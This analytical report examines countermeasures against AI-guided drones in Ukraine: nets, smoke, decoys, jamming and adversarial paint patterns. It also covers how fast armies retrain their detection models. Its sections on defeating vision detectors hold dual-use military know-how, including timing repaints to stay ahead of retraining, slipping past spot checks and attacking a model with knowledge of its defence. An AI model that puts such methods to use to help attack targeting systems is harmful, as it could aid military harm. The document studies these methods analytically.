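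The enemy can spot the crude changes. In a statistical plot of the clips, those with static, lower volume or a lower sampling rate formed separate clusters, while those with computed changes were much harder to tell from the originals. The enemy could also train a model on many sampling rates to guard against the lower rate. Static also can't make the software write a chosen phrase such as "continue forward". The experiment supports the sceptic where a soldier only wants the software to fail, but it provides little evidence about an attacker who needs a particular error or needs the error to go unnoticed.

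The main obstacle for an attacker was getting knowledge of the enemy's model, which the researchers provided. Computing the noise took only about a minute for each second of speech.

### Nets over roads and vehicles

Ukraine began netting its front-line roads in April 2025 and has since covered more than 2,200 km, according to UNN's *More than 2,200 km of anti-drone protection has been installed*. Crews stretch mesh between posts to form a tunnel. Vikna's *Антидронові сітки на дорогах* explains that FPV pilots often don't see the mesh in their poor video and fly into it, which tangles the propellers. The net acts on the drone itself, so it works the same way whether a pilot or a detector picked the truck.

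Much of the netting is second-hand. Vlasova, Butenko and Lister (2026), in *These nets used to catch fish. Now they're catching Russian drones*, describe Dutch tulip nets that stop small FPV drones and quadcopters, and stronger fishing nets that soldiers more often use over tanks and artillery.

Official prices for protecting roads from drones differ by a factor of about twelve. A regional official put netting in Kherson at roughly $40,000 per kilometre (Euromaidan Press, 2026, *Drones hunt anything that moves near front*). The government's plan for about 600 km of road would cost more than 12.8 billion hryvnias ($300 million), or about $500,000 per kilometre (Myronyshena, 2026, *Ukraine plans anti-drone protection for 600 kilometers of front-line roads*). Donated nets may explain part of the gap. Heavier construction may also contribute, since the protection ranges from netting to wire-mesh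 canopies and reinforced barriers. Protecting a 50-km supply road would cost $2 million at the lower price and $25 million at the higher one.

Evidence on how much protection the nets provide is vague. A spokesperson for Ukraine's Support Forces, which build many of the nets, said that successful attacks on netted routes drop "significantly", according to Meduza's *Lines of defense* (2025), but gave no number. A Kherson official told Vlasova and colleagues that the military destroys 80–95% of the drones Russia launches at the region's communities. He credited a combination of measures, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of the nets alone. At about 2,500 drones a week, that rate still lets 125 to 500 through each week.

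Nets need constant work. Vikna reports that one team can put up about 500 metres a day, and speeding drivers knock down posts almost daily. Wet snow made nets sag and tear near Kharkiv, according to Ta Nea's *Απόκοσμες εικόνες στον πόλεμο της Ουκρανίας* (2026). UNITED24 Media's *The last thing standing between civilians and Russian FPV drones* describes Russian troops trying to burn gaps in the nets. A drone that gets in through a hole can land inside the netted tunnel and wait for a vehicle. A very good pilot can also fly under the edge and along the road, though a soldier told Calibre Defence that few pilots are that skilled.

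Nets may also fail against heavy drones, but sources disagree. Vikna says a net can break a larger drone's wings and set off its warhead at a safe distance, whereas the DW correspondent Nick Connolly reported from the front-line town of Orikhiv that nets can't stop heavy drones. Both may be right, but about different drones and nets.

Even a net that fails can raise the attacker's costs. UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s retrograde net tunnels* quotes an assessment that nets can't guarantee protection but may force the attacker to use more drones per target. The layers of metal and mesh that Russian crews add to their vehicles also raise the attacker's costs. They can withstand repeated hits from small FPV drones, so one Ukrainian battalion now attacks single armoured vehicles with heavy drones that it would usually save for targets far behind the front. Axe (2026), in *To kill a Russian vehicle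 in one hit*, describes this as trading one expensive drone for a near-certain kill.

### Smoke

Smoke used to hide troops mainly from observers on the ground. Now it also has to hide them from above, so Ukrainian units use denser, longer-lasting mixtures that cover a position overhead as well as at the sides, according to Mediafax's *Capcana rușilor pentru militarii ucraineni. Cum îi forțează să iasă din adăposturi*. They use it during evacuations, among other things. Izvestia's *Закрытые «глаза»* reports that Russian troops have started to lay smoke with small ground robots because the vehicles that used to do it are large and easy to hit.

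Weather suggests how much an army gains when enemy drones cannot see or fly. A senior Ukrainian officer said that 30 to 40 Russian soldiers could slip into the city of Pokrovsk in fog or rain, but no more than 10 in fair weather, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian partial battlefield air interdiction enabled recent Russian advances in Pokrovsk*. A few smoke pots would achieve much less, because fog can cover a whole city for hours and rain also stops some drones from flying.

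Smoke is a poor substitute for a painted pattern on a moving truck, which crosses a 100-metre cloud in about seven seconds at 50 km/h. The cloud also reveals that somebody is there and blinds the unit's own drones and gunners. A painted pattern lasts all day and has neither of these drawbacks. Smoke is much better for the few minutes when stretcher-bearers have to cross a field, because it hides them from any camera that can't see through it, and the unit doesn't need to know anything about the enemy's software.

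### Decoys

Decoy prices vary even more than net prices. TechRadar's *From inflatable Chinese jets to fake F-16s*, which relays a Daily Telegraph investigation, reports that some Chinese-made inflatable aircraft cost only several hundred dollars. Dân Việt's *Tiêm kích bơm hơi*, an older account, reports that an inflatable T-80 tank from the Russian company Rusbal cost $16,000 and took about five minutes to inflate. Robitaille puts conventional decoys at €30,000 to €150,000.

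Prices are higher partly because customers want decoys that also look real on thermal cameras and radar. Interia's *Wielkie zakupy u sojusznika, Rosja zaopatruje się na potęgę. Nowe ustalenia* describes one of the Chinese manufacturer's advertisements, in which a saleswoman says that a client who had ordered 500 inflatable tanks came back for heating pads and metallic paint.

Robitaille quotes a rule for deciding how much realism to pay for in a decoy. The decoy should cost less than the equipment it imitates, and setting it up should take less effort than the enemy needs to find or destroy it. If a Shahed attack drone, which costs Russia as little as $35,000, destroys a €150,000 decoy, the decoy fails the second part of the rule, though it may have saved an air-defence launcher worth far more.

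A cheap decoy can work even when it looks wrong. In January 2026, a Russian unit used up a drone on a mock F-16 fighter at a Ukrainian airfield some 200 km behind the front. The mock-up's air intake was the wrong shape and its wings sagged, and the unit itself admitted that it had hit a fake, according to Večernji list's *Neugodno iznenađenje* (2026).

Russia also flies decoys, foam-and-plywood drones that make up roughly a third of its mass attacks and are meant to use up Ukraine's interceptors, according to Military Times' *Novel interceptor drones bend air-defense economics in Ukraine's favor* (2026). An interceptor drone costs $3,000 to $5,000 and succeeds a little over 60% of the time, so shooting down one decoy costs up to about $8,000 in interceptors, and far more if the defender fires a missile.

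Armies have long considered such deception worthwhile. Ryan and Singer (2025), in *The Future of Deception in War*, quote a US Army manual that lists its costs as time, material and risk and calls it "almost always worth the costs". That judgement is based on history, and they also quote an earlier RAND report that found relatively little scientific literature on military deception. Robitaille cites American studies from the 1980s and 1990s, before today's detectors, in which camouflage, concealment and deception greatly reduced correct attacks, especially when the plan included decoys.

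The evidence for crude measures is weaker than the sceptic assumes. Shrestha and colleagues subtracted the effect of an ordinary sticker when they measured the effect of their pattern, and nobody seems to have published a test of road nets nearly as strict. Still, the thousands of kilometres of netting are good evidence that the people who drive under it think it works.

### What a pattern would be worth

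The value of a pattern depends on how often it matters, which a simple formula can estimate:

benefit = n × s × d × V

Here n is the number of drone attacks that the truck faces while the pattern still works. The share of attackers that rely on a model to find or choose the truck is s, and d is the amount by which the pattern lowers the probability that such an attack destroys it. V is the value of the truck and its load. With figures invented for illustration, the result is

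20 × 0.05 × 0.1 × $60,000 = $6,000

One of the twenty attackers relies on a model, and the pattern lowers that attacker's chance of destroying the truck by ten percentage points, so the unit saves a tenth of a truck on average. That saving is worth far more than a $500 coat of paint, but less than a $1 million design programme.

The number of attacks varies widely by place. CNN reporters who walked between two Ukrainian positions counted at least 14 attacks or close encounters with drones in five hours. A truck on such a road might face twenty attacks in a day, while one further back might not face that many in a year. Changing the other figures also gives very different answers.

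| Illustrative case | s | d | V | Benefit over 20 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truck above | 0.05 | 0.1 | $60,000 | $6,000 |
| The same truck, with a pattern as weak as Shrestha and colleagues' | 0.05 | 0.013 | $60,000 | $780 |
| The same truck, on a road where half the drones choose their own targets | 0.5 | 0.1 | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| An air-defence radar | 0.05 | 0.1 | $10 million | $1 million |

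The second row is based on the largest net effect that Shrestha and colleagues found against a detector, 2.6 percentage points, and on the assumption that a drone destroys half the trucks it finds. The pattern would save barely more than the paint costs. Protecting the radar would justify a serious programme on its own, but an enemy who suspects that he has found a radar would probably have a person check the image, which would lower s.

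The formula also overstates the pattern's value, because the enemy can destroy a truck only once. Suppose each attack has a 10% chance of destroying an unpainted truck. That truck then has a 12.2% chance of surviving twenty attacks, and a painted one has a 13.6% chance, a gain worth only about $850. The full $6,000 is correct if the unit replaces every truck it loses and n counts attacks on both the original truck and its replacements. But that unit would lose about two trucks in twenty attacks and have to paint three, so each paint job would save about $2,000.

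A pattern can also do harm, for instance if a garish truck catches a pilot's eye. In the first example, 95% of the attackers don't depend on a model. If the paint raises their chance of destroying the truck by x, the benefit disappears when

0.95 × x = 0.05 × 0.1

which gives x = 0.005. Half a percentage point of extra risk from human pilots is enough to cancel the gain. As long as few drones choose their own targets, a pattern has to be almost as inconspicuous to people as ordinary paint, which is likely to make it less effective.

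The same method shows why armies bought nets first. Suppose a net also lowers the chance of a kill by ten points, but does so in 80% of attacks because it stops small drones of every kind. It then saves $4,800 per attack, compared with $300 for the pattern. A kilometre of net pays for itself after nine attacks on that kilometre at the Kherson price, or 105 at the national price. The net also protects ambulances and every other vehicle on the road. But the pattern goes wherever the truck goes, including roads where crews can't put up nets.

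The best economic argument for patterns is that an army can spread the cost of a design over many trucks. If each paint job is worth $2,000 and costs $500, a $1 million design programme breaks even after about 670 trucks. Armies at war operate on a much larger scale than that. Even if the count in *Ukraine has wrecked more than 100,000 Russian vehicles by hitting the roads* (Mukhina, 2026) is much too high, a pattern used on 10,000 trucks would add only $100 of design cost to each. Nets and smoke offer no such saving, because each new kilometre needs more mesh and each crossing needs more smoke.

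The drawback is that a pattern that doesn't transfer to the enemy's model fails on all 10,000 trucks.

### How jamming leads to drones that choose for themselves

Jamming has been one of the most effective crude measures against drones. Ukrainian units use anti-drone rifles, backpack jammers, vehicle-mounted systems and large stationary stations. The 7th Air Assault Corps reports in *95% of enemy drones neutralized by EW systems* (2025) that it suppresses up to 95% of enemy drones with such equipment. It published the figure on the annual day of Ukraine's electronic-warfare specialists, and 95% is a maximum, so the rate may be much lower on some days.

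Jamming requires no knowledge of the enemy's detector and can protect everything within the jammer's range at once. But it doesn't work against a drone that doesn't need a radio link to its pilot.

Drone makers have found two ways to do without the radio link. One is to unreel a fibre-optic cable behind the drone that carries video to the pilot and his commands back. These drones made electronic warfare less reliable and helped spread the use of nets, according to tportal's *Ukrajinska zaštita od dronova*. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian drone innovations are likely achieving effects battlefield air interdiction* cites Ukrainian officials who said that Russian drones, particularly fibre-optic ones, kept the supply roads to Pokrovsk and two nearby towns under fire. Ukraine responded by netting roads.

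Adversarial patterns do not protect against a fibre-optic drone, because its pilot sees a clear picture until impact. The right tools are camouflage nets, smoke and decoys, which hide the target from the pilot or draw attention away from it.

The other way is to let the drone steer itself, in which case jamming does give adversarial patterns a chance to work. But a drone counts towards s in the formula only if its detector has to find or choose the target, not if it merely tracks a truck the pilot has already marked.

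Suppose the enemy sends 100 drones, of which 80 need a radio link, 15 use cable and 5 choose their own targets. If the truck's jammer stops 95% of the radio drones, 24 drones remain, and the share that choose their own targets rises from 5% to about 21%.

| | Sent | Still able to attack |
|---|---|---|
| Radio | 80 | 4 |
| Fibre-optic cable | 15 | 15 |
| Own choice of target | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 100 | 24 |

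Before the jamming, one attacker in twenty relied on a model. Afterwards about one in five does, because jamming has cut the number of attackers to about a quarter. The pattern still works against the same five drones, so the higher share doesn't make it four times as valuable. But those five are now a large part of the remaining danger, and the unit has already used the cheap remedy, jamming, against the rest.

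The pattern becomes more valuable if the enemy responds to jamming by refitting its radio drones to choose their own targets. If it refits 40 of them, the pattern can work against 45 drones instead of 5, and its benefit rises ninefold. The better an army is at jamming, the stronger the enemy's reason to do this. The enemy could also switch to drones controlled by cable, as Russia has evidently done on a large scale, but the length of the cable limits their range.

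The sceptic's premise therefore holds best in a war where pilots steer most drones by radio, because jamming, nets and smoke then stop them more cheaply than any adversarial pattern could. Successful jamming weakens the premise by encouraging a switch to drones that choose their own targets. Nets and smoke still work against those drones, so patterns supplement them rather than replace them.

### Combining patterns with nets and decoys

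A driver can use both a pattern and a net. Ukrainian crews already combine several layers, and often hang ordinary camouflage netting with the anti-drone mesh to blur the outlines of what is underneath, according to Vikna. But each measure reduces the benefit of adding another. If a net stops half of the attacks that would otherwise have reached the truck, the pattern's benefit in the first example drops from $6,000 to $3,000. The mesh may also cover part of the pattern or break it up in the camera's picture, so the pattern's designers would have to optimise for views through mesh as well. Smoke combines less well with a pattern, because smoke that hides the truck from the camera also hides the pattern.

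Adversarial patterns can work better with decoys than alone. Suppose a drone attacks whichever object its detector scores highest. A real truck scores 0.70 and an inflatable one beside it scores 0.60, so the drone attacks the real truck. A pattern then lowers the real truck's score to 0.55. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector still finds the truck, so the pattern has failed by Shrestha and colleagues' measure. But the inflatable truck now has the higher score, so the drone attacks it instead.

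A pattern too weak to hide a truck could still be strong enough to redirect a drone to a decoy, for the price of some paint and an inflatable that may cost a few hundred dollars. The designer could instead raise the decoy's detection score, leaving the real truck in its ordinary paint so that it doesn't attract pilots. Both approaches depend on how the drone chooses among several targets. Changing which truck scores highest would make no difference if the drone attacks the first one it detects, or the nearest.

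## How long an attack works before the model is retrained

A painted pattern that sends a drone to a decoy is useful only while the drone's detector keeps making the same mistake. The sceptic's sixth premise is that the enemy soon corrects the mistake by adding pictures of painted trucks to the training data. The pattern's shelf life is the time until that correction reaches the enemy's weapons. Zhang and colleagues compare this contest to the Second World War, when each side kept finding ways to defeat the other's radar and radio. Success depended on how quickly an army recognised that a device no longer worked and replaced it.

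### Four stages of a repair

| Stage | Work involved | RAND's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | A person or a statistic reveals that the model misses painted trucks | Highly variable |
| Collecting and labelling | Staff find pictures of painted trucks and draw boxes around them | Days to weeks, including the next stage |
| Retraining and testing | Developers update the model and check that it still works elsewhere | Days to weeks, including the previous stage |
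| Deploying | The new version reaches every computer that runs the model | Hours |

The estimates are rough judgements, not measurements. Zhang's group expected the time needed to notice an attack to depend on luck, how often staff make spot checks and whether statistics raise an alert. If the remedy includes new procedures, training people to follow them takes weeks.

Zhang and colleagues wrote that once an army has detected an attack, updating the model against that specific example is "often trivial". Their evidence is the simulated radar test described earlier, in which a corner reflector at the centre of each vehicle reduced a detector's mean average precision from 57% to 32%. Retraining the detector on vehicles with reflectors raised its precision to 56%.

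The test shows that a model can learn to ignore a disturbance that always looks the same and appears in the same place, but not what happens when the enemy moves the reflectors. The researchers also expected that a large enough reflector would obscure a vehicle completely, and retraining can't recover a vehicle that the image no longer shows. Smoke keeps working after retraining for the same reason. An adversarial pattern leaves the vehicle visible, so retraining might correct the model's mistake.

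### Documented retraining times

Project Maven provides the fastest documented case of retraining. Its team trained the first models on drone video from the Middle East. In December 2017, it sent them to Africa, where the landscape was different and the models made mistakes. C4ISRNET's *What the Pentagon is learning from its massive machine learning project* (2018) reports that staff there retrained the software six times in five days, according to Lieutenant Colonel Garry Floyd, Maven's deputy chief. UAS Vision quotes Shanahan, another Maven leader, as saying the same six updates took about eight days.

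According to Floyd, the analysts' screens had a button labelled "train AI". When analysts saw a mistake, such as a palm tree marked as a person, they pressed the button to save the frames just before and after the mistake. Staff labelled those frames correctly, the developer retrained the model and the team sent the new version back to the field. This took about a day, sometimes less.

Later versions of Maven had a slower regular schedule. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the Maven Smart System in 90-day cycles of development, testing, feedback and production, timed to match its exercises. Urgent repairs could be faster, as when soldiers noticed that changing weather made an algorithm perform worse and worked with the developers to improve it.

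Official approval can add to the delay. The NGA invites companies to submit computer-vision models to a 90-day accreditation process, according to ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* (2026). MeriTalk reported in 2025 that the agency had accredited only two models. It isn't clear whether an updated model must be accredited again. If so, a pattern would keep working for at least three months.

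The US Navy's Project AMMO updates the models that underwater drones use to recognise mines. Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs* reports that an exercise in autumn 2023 cut the time for an update by 97%, from six months to a few days. *What the Navy AI and data strategy asks of defense programs*, by the contractor Domino Data Lab, claims that retraining takes six days and deployment another six, while the case study *U.S. Navy improves underwater mine detection with Domino Data Lab* gives two weeks for each. If deployment starts only after retraining ends, an update takes 12 days by the first account and four weeks by the second.

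The Navy apparently believes in the method, since it awarded Domino a contract worth up to $99.7 million in April 2026 (Stone, 2026, *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino for options*). A company executive told Stone that drones trained on Russian mines in the Baltic could be ready for Iranian ones in a week instead of a year. The Navy had not commented when the report appeared.

Ukraine has more battlefield pictures than any of these programmes had, but its defence ministry has not given a retraining time. More than 100 companies train models on its Brave1 Dataroom, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*. The Dataroom concentrates on aerial targets such as Shahed drones, so a second platform, Avengers Labs, is more relevant to trucks. It offers millions of labelled frames from combat flights. Euromaidan Press' *9,000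 drones, terabytes a day* quotes the defence minister saying that such frames already train the networks that find ground and air targets in Delta, a Ukrainian battlefield system.

Breaking Defense (2025) reported that Ukrainian developers often retrain a model for one sector of the front and one type of drone. This probably helps them respond to a paint pattern that appears on one road. But a correction to one sector's model may not reach the others. If a truck with that pattern moves 100 kilometres, it might face detectors that have not been trained on it.

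Deployment may also take longer on drones than RAND's estimate of hours. According to CSIS, Ukrainian makers supply much of the recognition software on small chips that fit many kinds of drone. Someone has to update each chip, or the old model stays in use until the old drones are gone. If an army had 2,000 Hornets in storage and put a new model only into new drones, it would take about 18 days to use up the old ones at the reported rate of about 110 a day.

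None of these programmes has published a case of retraining a model against an adversarial pattern. Maven retrained for a new landscape and AMMO for new types of mine. Their retraining times show how fast an army can update a model once it knows what is wrong and has the pictures it needs.

### Repainting faster than the enemy retrains

The attacker can respond to an update by repainting. Suppose the defender needs L days to correct the model after a new pattern appears, and the attacker paints a new pattern every R days. If each new pattern fools the current model and each correction is complete, a pattern is working for this share of the time:

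share = L / R

If L is longer than R, the share is 100%, because the attacker repaints before the correction arrives.

| Defender's time, L | Attacker repaints every 30 days | Attacker repaints every 7 days |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 10% | 43% |
| 14 days | 47% | 100% |
| 90 days | 100% | 100% |

Reducing L from 14 days to 3 therefore helps a lot against a slow attacker, but less against a fast one, whose patterns would still work almost half the time.

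How often the attacker should repaint depends on the cost. Let b be what a working pattern saves per day and c the price of a paint job. Each pattern saves b × L before the defender corrects the model, so repainting pays if

b × L > c

If it does, the best time to repaint is just after the correction, when R equals L. To recover the cost of a $500 paint job, the pattern has to save more than $36 a day if it lasts 14 days, or $167 a day if it lasts 3. The truck in the earlier cost example saved $300 per drone attack. At one attack a day, repainting would pay even against a defender who needed only three days. At one a month, the saving would be $10 a day, and the pattern would have to last 50 days to break even.

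Both results are too favorable to the attacker. A new pattern may not fool the corrected model, and if only half of new patterns do, the shares in the table fall by half. The attacker also has to pay for new designs and doesn't know when the defender has updated the model. Russian crews who changed the stripes on their trucks every month would not know this either.

### Noticing trucks that nobody marked

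The fastest retraining times above are all counted from when somebody notices a mistake. Maven's button works well when the model marks a palm tree as a person, but when the model misses a truck, there is no box to prompt an analyst to press the button. A pattern that creates false targets should therefore stop working much sooner than one that hides real targets.

Spot checks can find hidden trucks, but the delay depends on how many trucks carry the pattern. Suppose each painted truck appears in five pictures a day, staff check a random 1% of all pictures, and they recognise every truck they see. The chance that they find a single painted truck on a given day is

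1 − 0.99⁵ = 4.9%

so they need about 20 days on average. With forty painted trucks there are 200 such pictures a day, the daily chance rises to 87%, and the average delay is little more than one day. If the rest of the repair takes six days and the attacker repaints every 30, the pattern works about 68% of the time on one truck but only about 24% of the time on forty. The first figure allows for the periods in which staff find the truck so late, or not at all, that the attacker repaints before the correction arrives.

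The more trucks carry a pattern, the sooner somebody notices it. This weakens the economic argument for patterns, which depends on spreading the cost of one design over thousands of trucks. An army might do better to keep a pattern for a few valuable vehicles, or to give each unit a different one.

The defender also needs pictures of the pattern to retrain the model. A surveillance drone's video is saved, so staff who discover the pattern can search old footage for more examples. A strike drone that loses its link sends nothing back, and it destroys itself if it hits something, so the flights on which a pattern matters most produce the fewest training examples. Developers can partly make up for this shortage by pasting a photographed pattern onto trucks in ordinary pictures, much as Zhang's group added its reflectors by computer.

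### Training against patterns nobody has seen

Learning one pattern need not protect a model against the next, just as the pattern-spotting model in *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery* missed two unfamiliar designs. Adversarial training is supposed to solve this problem by preparing the model for the worst pattern an attacker could compute. It looks for the weights w that solve

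minimise over w the average of [ maximum over p of L(w, x, p) ]

Here L is the loss when pattern p appears in image x. In each round, the program computes the most damaging pattern for the current model, then adjusts the weights to withstand it. This takes a lot of computation and usually a lot of data. Wang and colleagues tried it in their work on ARMOR with fewer than 1,000 labelled pictures, and training was highly unstable and the results were bad in every setting.

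ARMOR, which they published in August 2026, replaces the computed patterns with random ones. They started with YOLOv3, already trained to find cars from above, and 780 labelled pictures of the street in Du and colleagues' experiment. Training has three phases:

1. The model learns from ordinary pictures of the street, including copies with simulated rain, snow and fog.
2. The program blacks out everything outside the boxes that mark the cars and puts a patch of random pixels on each car, so that the model has to recognise cars by their own features despite the patch.
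3. The program adds the ordinary pictures again. Without this phase, the model treats much of the background as cars, because in the second phase everything that wasn't black was a car.

The researchers then put adversarial patterns on the cars' roofs. One attacker knew only the original model, while the other knew the retrained model and its defence. The table gives each model's average confidence in detecting the cars. This should exceed the usual detection threshold of 0.5.

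| Pattern on the roof | Original model | Ordinary retraining | ARMOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Computed on the original model | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.73 |
| Computed with knowledge of the defence | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.62 |
| Printed, computed on the original model | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.75 |

The second column matters for the sceptic's premise because most patterns computed on the old model still worked after ordinary retraining. That retraining used hundreds of new pictures from the right street, but none showed an adversarial pattern. A routine update may therefore not shorten the time a pattern works, even if the attacker computed it on an outdated model from a captured drone. To do that, the defender has to train the model specifically against such patterns.

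ARMOR suggests that an army can retrain its model before seeing any adversarial pattern, which would remove the delay in noticing an attack. It worked much better than the other defences the researchers tested, which scored between 0.14 and 0.30 against an attacker who knew how they worked. On drone video of a car park, ARMOR scored 0.71 against such an attacker after training on only 541 pictures.

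An average of 0.62 still leaves some cars undetected, however. If the scores follow a bell curve with the reported spread, about 27% of them fall below 0.5. Wang and colleagues also tried five variations of the attack. The most effective one started from a random pattern instead of the one that had fooled the original model, and it reduced the average to 0.48. An attacker may therefore do better by starting again than by adapting an old pattern.

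The defence also has a drawback that a quick test could miss. When the researchers filmed palm-sized model cars with motion blur, ARMOR's confidence in cars without patterns was only 0.65, compared with 0.95 after ordinary retraining. They suspect that it had learned to rely on details that blur removes. An army that rushed such an update into service might protect its drones against painted trucks but make them worse at finding fast ones. Testing for this takes time, which lengthens L.

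A defender who suspects an attack may be able to respond faster than by retraining, by lowering the model's confidence threshold. Against an attacker who knew the model, the ordinarily retrained version had an average confidence of just 0.14, but its average precision was still 95%. The cars still scored higher than almost everything else in the pictures, so a threshold well below 0.14 would have recovered many of them with few false boxes. Floyd described a control in Maven that let users make this change in seconds, for example from 80% to 20%, to find objects they would otherwise overlook. A lower threshold would probably produce many more false boxes over varied countryside than over the one street where the model was trained, and users will lower it only if they already suspect that trucks are missing.

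## What can be known about use in combat

Ukrainian drone crews have had a reason to suspect that their detectors miss some trucks since late May 2026, when pictures appeared of Russian army trucks covered in bold stripes. Russia had already laid old tyres on its bombers in 2023, apparently to confuse the guidance of incoming weapons. What either case says about adversarial attacks depends on three questions:

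- Did the attacking drone or missile rely on a model to find or choose its target?
- Did someone design the pattern against that model?
- Did the pattern change the outcome?

A case is an adversarial attack in the narrow sense only if the answer to all three questions is yes. If only the second answer is no, the case still shows that an unusual appearance can defeat a fielded detector.

### Stripes on Russian trucks

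In these reports, the stated purpose of the zebra stripes on Russian trucks comes from bloggers and outside experts, not from the Russian army. A photograph of a striped Kamaz truck appeared on Telegram on 31 May 2026, and a Russian military blogger captioned it as an attempt to confuse the guidance of enemy drones, according to Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026). A day later, *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) described several such pictures of Kamaz and Ural heavy trucks, some with roughly straight stripes and others with leaf-like swirls. The paint covered most of each vehicle, including the wheels. Lenta.ru's *Грузовики ВС России защитили «зеброй» от дронов* (2026), which took its pictures from a Telegram channel, said that troops had begun to experiment and that the stripes "are believed"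 to stop an AI drone from locking on.

The trucks were using supply roads targeted by Ukraine's "middle strike" campaign, which reaches up to 200 km behind the front. Tochnyi, a group that monitors the war through public sources, located 130 strikes on Russian logistics vehicles in May, according to a Telegraph report relayed by Dnes.bg (2026). Most accounts mention the Hornet drone, which costs $4,600 according to that report and $6,000 according to RFE/RL. Its developers reportedly trained it on thousands of hours of video of Russian military targets.

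Geert De Cubber, a specialist in autonomous systems at Belgium's military academy, told RFE/RL that a model learns to associate colours, patterns and textures with a label. A detector of Russian trucks might therefore rely on forest-green paint or the letter Z that Russian forces put on their vehicles. If the stripes weren't in its training data, he said, they would "certainly have an effect". Developers can't simply make the detector more tolerant, because it might then mark school buses as military buses. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas expected any one design to work only briefly. He expected Ukraine to retrain on thousands of pictures of striped vehicles and the Russians to change the paint in response, after which the cycle would repeat.

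Some Ukrainian analysts thought the idea made almost no sense. UNIAN's *Камуфляж "под зебру" может обмануть украинские дроны* (2026) reports their argument that naval dazzle paint was meant to deceive optical rangefinders, worked only for large ships at long distances, and has no bearing on machine vision. This is a good objection to the comparison with warships, but it doesn't refute Humphreys's argument, which depends only on the stripes being missing from the training data.

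The type of camera could matter more. Newdick points out that stripes may not affect an infrared camera. According to a comment in RUSI's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), the effect also depends on how the drone combines its ordinary and thermal cameras, and on whether the paint reduces the truck's heat signature. Stripes might even help Ukraine, which could train drones to look for them because nothing else on the battlefield looks like them.

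### What the reports answer about the trucks

Most Hornet strikes reportedly use AI guidance and targeting, but it isn't clear how much the choice of target depends on the model. Ukraine's defence ministry says AI is increasingly part of its middle-strike drones, according to *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare* (Euromaidan Press, 2026). A drone officer of the Azov Corps told The War Zone that the software can recognise and engage a target on its own, but that his unit's policy is to leave the decision to the operator. Yet Humphreys's own group, the Radionavigation Laboratory, wrote in July that remote operators still flew the drones (*Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine*, 2026).

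These accounts are compatible if the software draws a box around a truck, the operator approves the target and the software steers the drone in. Stripes could then work only if the operator relies on the box to notice the truck. That is plausible, because RFE/RL says this method could let one person supervise several drones at once, and that person can't watch every screen. But "autonomous" can also describe a much simpler drone. *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) cites a Russian security source who said that most of the drones striking Russia fly pre-programmed routes. Such a drone may not use image recognition at all, in which case a pattern would have no effect on it.

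There is no published evidence that anyone designed the stripes against the Hornet's model. Russia captured and dismantled a Hornet, but reportedly without the software that makes it work (Euromaidan Press, *Russia captures Hornet AI drone that Ukraine uses to cut logistics*). The painters could still have designed the stripes against a substitute model. It seems more likely that soldiers were trying out ideas, because two very different designs appeared within a few days, but the photographs can't prove this.

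The swirls were probably an experiment run in parallel with the zebra stripes, not a response to retraining, because Newdick showed both designs on 1 June, when the first pictures were only days old. RFE/RL later suggested that the swirls might instead be the next step after the stripes, which would fit the cycle that Humphreys predicted.

A clearer change followed later in June, when residents of Crimea saw a military Ural truck with a blue cab, an orange body and welded-on parts that made it look like a civilian tipper, according to UNIAN's *И "зебра" не помогает* (2026). The driver wore civilian clothes, and only the black number plate showed that the truck was military. The disguise is meant to fool people as well as software. It suggests that at least one unit didn't trust stripes to protect it, although that unit may never have tried them. Defense Express, the Ukrainian outlet that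 UNIAN relays, says that such disguises violate humanitarian law and endanger civilians.

It is not known whether the stripes saved any trucks by making a Hornet overlook them. A spokesman for Brave1, Ukraine's defence-technology initiative, confirmed to RFE/RL that the Russians were "continuously testing new camouflage" and that Ukraine was adapting too, but he had "no comment on the specifics". He also said that a human always authorises a strike. In July, UNIAN reported that he had told The Economist that Ukraine was adapting faster. The Azov officer said in June that no Russian countermeasure was effective yet.

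Later reports credit guns with protecting the roads. In October, Yesina (2026), in Rossiyskaya Gazeta, described dashcam footage of a Hornet diving at the first vehicle of a fuel convoy, whose gunners shot it down. Zvezda, the Russian military's television channel, showed another Hornet that a machine-gun crew had shot down on the R-280 highway (*«Звезда» показала сбитый Hornet, ВСУ атакуют такими мирный транспорт*, 2026). Hornets were evidently still attacking traffic months after the first stripes appeared, so nothing had removed the threat altogether, but these reports don't show how painted trucks fared compared with plain ones.

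### Tyres on aircraft

Satellite pictures from August 2023 showed car tyres covering the wings and upper fuselage of a Tu-95 bomber at Engels-2, a Russian air base about 300 miles from Ukraine. In *Russia is covering aircraft with car tires to protect them*, a CNN report in Saudi Gazette, one expert suggested that the tyres might stop fragments from an explosion above the plane, while a drone manufacturer thought they might reduce its heat signature. A NATO official said they were probably meant to protect against drones, but added, "We don't know if this will have any effect."

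The War Zone preferred a third explanation, that the tyres were there to confuse missiles that recognise targets by their image. Ukraine had recently received Storm Shadow cruise missiles with infrared imaging seekers, and was starting to use a land-attack version of its own Neptune missile that reportedly has one too. Such a seeker compares its camera's image with a stored library of images. Tyres would change the plane's outline and heat pattern, so that it no longer matches the stored images.

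A year later, the outlet said in *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) that the US military had confirmed this. Its source was Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, who spoke at a public event in September 2024. According to the transcript, CSIS's *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight* (2024), she called tyres on wings the "classic unclassified example" of a change that makes it hard for many computer-vision models to identify a plane. She was discussing how slowly models are retrained. If an army needs six months to teach its model about tyres, she said, the enemy can put something else on top of the plane the next day.

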